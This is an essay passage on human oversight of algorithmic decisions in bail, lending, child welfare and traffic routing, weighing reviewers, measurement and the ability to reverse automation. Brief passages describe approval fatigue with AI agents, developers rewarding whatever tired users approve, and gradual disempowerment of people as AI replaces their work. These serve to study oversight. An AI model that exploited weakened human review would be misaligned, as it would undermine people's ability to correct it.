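Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system seem acceptable and shifting the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such an unreliable system.

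Performativity strengthens Green's case, because reviewers can make the collective outcome worse even when every override looks right. In the earlier traffic example, the best app sends a quarter of drivers down the side road, which takes them 30 minutes, and leaves the rest on the main road for 40. A reviewer who checked one main-road driver's route would see that the side road was ten minutes faster and switch the driver to it. If reviewers kept doing this until the side road was no longer faster, half the drivers would be on each road and everyone would take 40 minutes, compared with an average of 37.5 under the app alone.

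*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in employment services. A government might choose an algorithm to reduce unemployment across several groups, while each caseworker decides about individual people in one area and can't coordinate with the others. In tests on a standard dataset, even a few overrides by reviewers could have a large effect on the overall goal. The paper argues that reviewers need to know what the system is meant to achieve. Knowing the goal would help a traffic reviewer only if she could also see how many drivers were already on each road.

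Software agents that carry out long tasks make reviewing harder because they produce so much to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get constant requests for permission stop paying close attention to them. If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and each request took two minutes to check properly, its user would spend nearly seven hours checking. They also warn of a feedback loop in which a developer who trains later agents on users' approvals could end up rewarding whatever tired users let through.

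Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, and then get public approval. He doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the reviewers, but his scheme would let an algorithm make some decisions mainly or entirely alone if it was trustworthy and the decision needed little discretion. The scheme's weak point is that it relies largely on testing before adoption to establish trustworthiness, and such testing can't show how accurate the algorithm will be once people respond to it. Green would also have agencies monitor how staff use the algorithm after adoption, and they could extend this monitoring to the algorithm's effects on outcomes.

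### Comparing people and AI on equal terms

Human decisions also change the outcomes used to judge them, so evidence that an AI system causes some of the defaults it predicts isn't by itself a reason to keep people in the decisions. The usual comparison on past cases is also uneven. People were making the decisions when the institution recorded those outcomes, so the measured accuracy of their judgements includes the effects of their own decisions, while the AI's doesn't include the effects of its decisions. This could bias the comparison in either direction. If loan officers charged higher rates to applicants they distrusted, and some defaulted because of it, the officers look better at predicting default than they were. If they instead gave struggling borrowers extra help that worked, their worries look mistaken. A fair test would compare both on outcomes recorded while each was making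 the decisions, and would measure the welfare of the people affected as well as prediction error.

AI systems differ from individual decision-makers in how many people one rule affects, how uniformly it applies and how fast it works. A rule that affects many people can prompt reactions that would otherwise not be worth the effort. Suppose a developer could write software for $50,000 that makes phone users look creditworthy, and sell it for $5 a copy. She would need 10,000 customers to cover her costs. She may find them if every lender uses the same score, but probably not if hundreds of loan officers each look for different things.

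Uniformity also means that an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply. Speed matters because outcomes take time to appear. If a mistake takes two years to show up in defaults, an officer who makes two loans a day will have repeated it in about 1,000 loans, while a system that makes 1,000 a day will have repeated it in 730,000. But the bank can correct the system everywhere in an afternoon, whereas changing the habits of hundreds of officers might take years.

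These are good reasons to adopt a system gradually and to avoid having every institution use the same one. They are weaker reasons to involve a person in each decision, since a national rule written and applied by people can be just as uniform. A reviewer who follows the system nearly every time wouldn't change its scale, and one who checked every case properly would mostly slow it down.

### The case against predictive optimisation

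A more radical response is to question whether institutions should base such decisions on predictions at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. The paper illustrates the dangers with a fictional state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk, expecting 15% fewer accidents among teenagers. But families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and teenagers who pass come to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks.

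The minimum age in this example is also a uniform rule, and a crude one. But nobody can change their age to pass it, and families know years in advance when a child will be able to drive. The new rule is worse because it depends on things people can change without becoming safer drivers, and because passing it affects how they drive.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation, and studied eight especially consequential ones. They make seven objections to predictive optimisation, including that the measured outcome often differs from what the institution cares about and that people's lives are hard to predict. Three of the objections involve performativity. A decision can change the outcome for the person it concerns, a decision can change who applies in future, and people can change their behaviour to suit the rule.

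Wang and colleagues also challenge a well-known defence of prediction by Jon Kleinberg and other researchers, who argued in an earlier paper that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That decision requires only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no policy problem where one could ignore how the decision would affect the outcome. Bail comes fairly close for defendants in jail, who can't miss court, but a high bail amount may itself make a released defendant more likely to reoffend.

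The paper concludes that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, and that critics shouldn't have to prove harm first. This is persuasive where a developer's main evidence is accuracy on old records, since those records leave out the disputed effects. The eight case studies show that the objections apply, but they don't measure how much harm each system does compared with what it replaced. Several of the objections also apply to people. Judges can't see a defendant's future either, and nobody requires them to prove that their decisions do more good than harm. Institutions that demanded proof only from developers could keep a worse way of making decisions just because it was already in place.

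Wang and colleagues' argument better supports giving people the power to refuse or withdraw a whole system than adding a reviewer. Their criticism also applies, though less strongly, to systems that give a score to a person who makes the final decision. If the state shouldn't use predicted accident risk to issue driving licences, having an official confirm each refusal wouldn't solve the problem.

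### Delegation with continued measurement

Someone could accept all of this and still want AI to make the individual decisions, on the view that performativity is a measurement problem and an institution should respond by measuring better. The institution would let the system decide, keep a randomly chosen comparison group, track total outcomes, and give named people the authority to change or stop the system. This would keep systemic oversight but give up most real-time oversight.

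The case for this is strong where reviewers tend to make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did. It could also be a better use of staff. Reviewing 100,000 decisions for ten minutes each takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. Those people could instead run trials, interview people affected by the decisions and investigate unusual results.

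Some decisions would need a person even if predictions had no effect on outcomes, for example because they involve mercy or an explanation that doesn't fit on a form.

Delegation also depends on institutions wanting to find out what their systems do. A petrol company whose software raises margins has little reason to measure the cost to drivers, and still less to switch the software off. A promise to keep measuring is therefore worth little unless someone can enforce it. A regulator would have to do the measuring, or a law would have to require it and let outsiders check the results. The problem isn't specific to AI, since companies also ignore the harm their employees do.

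### Keeping the ability to change course

Measurement helps only if the institution can act on the results. If the people who used to make the decisions have left or forgotten how, a court or bank might keep using a system it knows no longer works well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of what people do, those institutions need them less, so people could gradually lose influence even if no system ever rebelled and each replacement seemed reasonable on its own. This is a theoretical argument about a possible future, and automating bail hearings in one city would contribute very little to such a loss of influence. Still, many such replacements could together weaken people's power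 to reverse them, and a trial in one court would miss that effect.

The evidence on individual skills is more direct but still limited. Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to take over. They review research that links long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, and describe experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan. They wrote a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary or self-reported. The evidence makes skill loss plausible but doesn't show how much worse a court's decisions would be if judges took over again after ten years.

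The hotline staff in the Allegheny study had learned to assess cases before the hotline began using scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors. If a fifth of the staff left each year, about a third of the original group would remain after five years. A study done soon after adoption could therefore make oversight look more effective than it would later be.

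Encouragingly, Wisconsin could withdraw its dropout scores with a letter to school districts because counsellors had continued to decide which students to help. By contrast, the hospitals in the multicentre sepsis study relied on their alerts so much that they wouldn't turn them off even for a test. The difference may have more to do with the danger of missing sepsis than with lost skill, but either way the hospitals were less free to stop using them.

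A bank could change course without returning decisions to people, by going back to an earlier model or buying one from another supplier. That would be enough if the current model were the only faulty one. Switching models would help much less if borrowers had learned to game the features that all the models used, or if every supplier had trained on records that the faulty model had helped to create.

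Keeping people in the process doesn't preserve their skill if they only approve the AI's decisions, because approving a decision is different practice from making one. It would be better to have people decide a random share of cases without seeing the AI's output. If people make 20 errors in every 100 cases and the AI makes 15, having people decide 5% of cases would add one error for every 400 cases overall. The institution would gain practised staff, independent judgements and a comparison group.

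In a system with 100,000 cases a year, that share would be 5,000 cases. At two hours each, they would keep about six people busy full time. Those six would probably keep their skills better than hundreds of employees who each decided a few cases a year. But they could develop shared habits, and they couldn't take over all 100,000 cases at short notice, though they could train the people who would.
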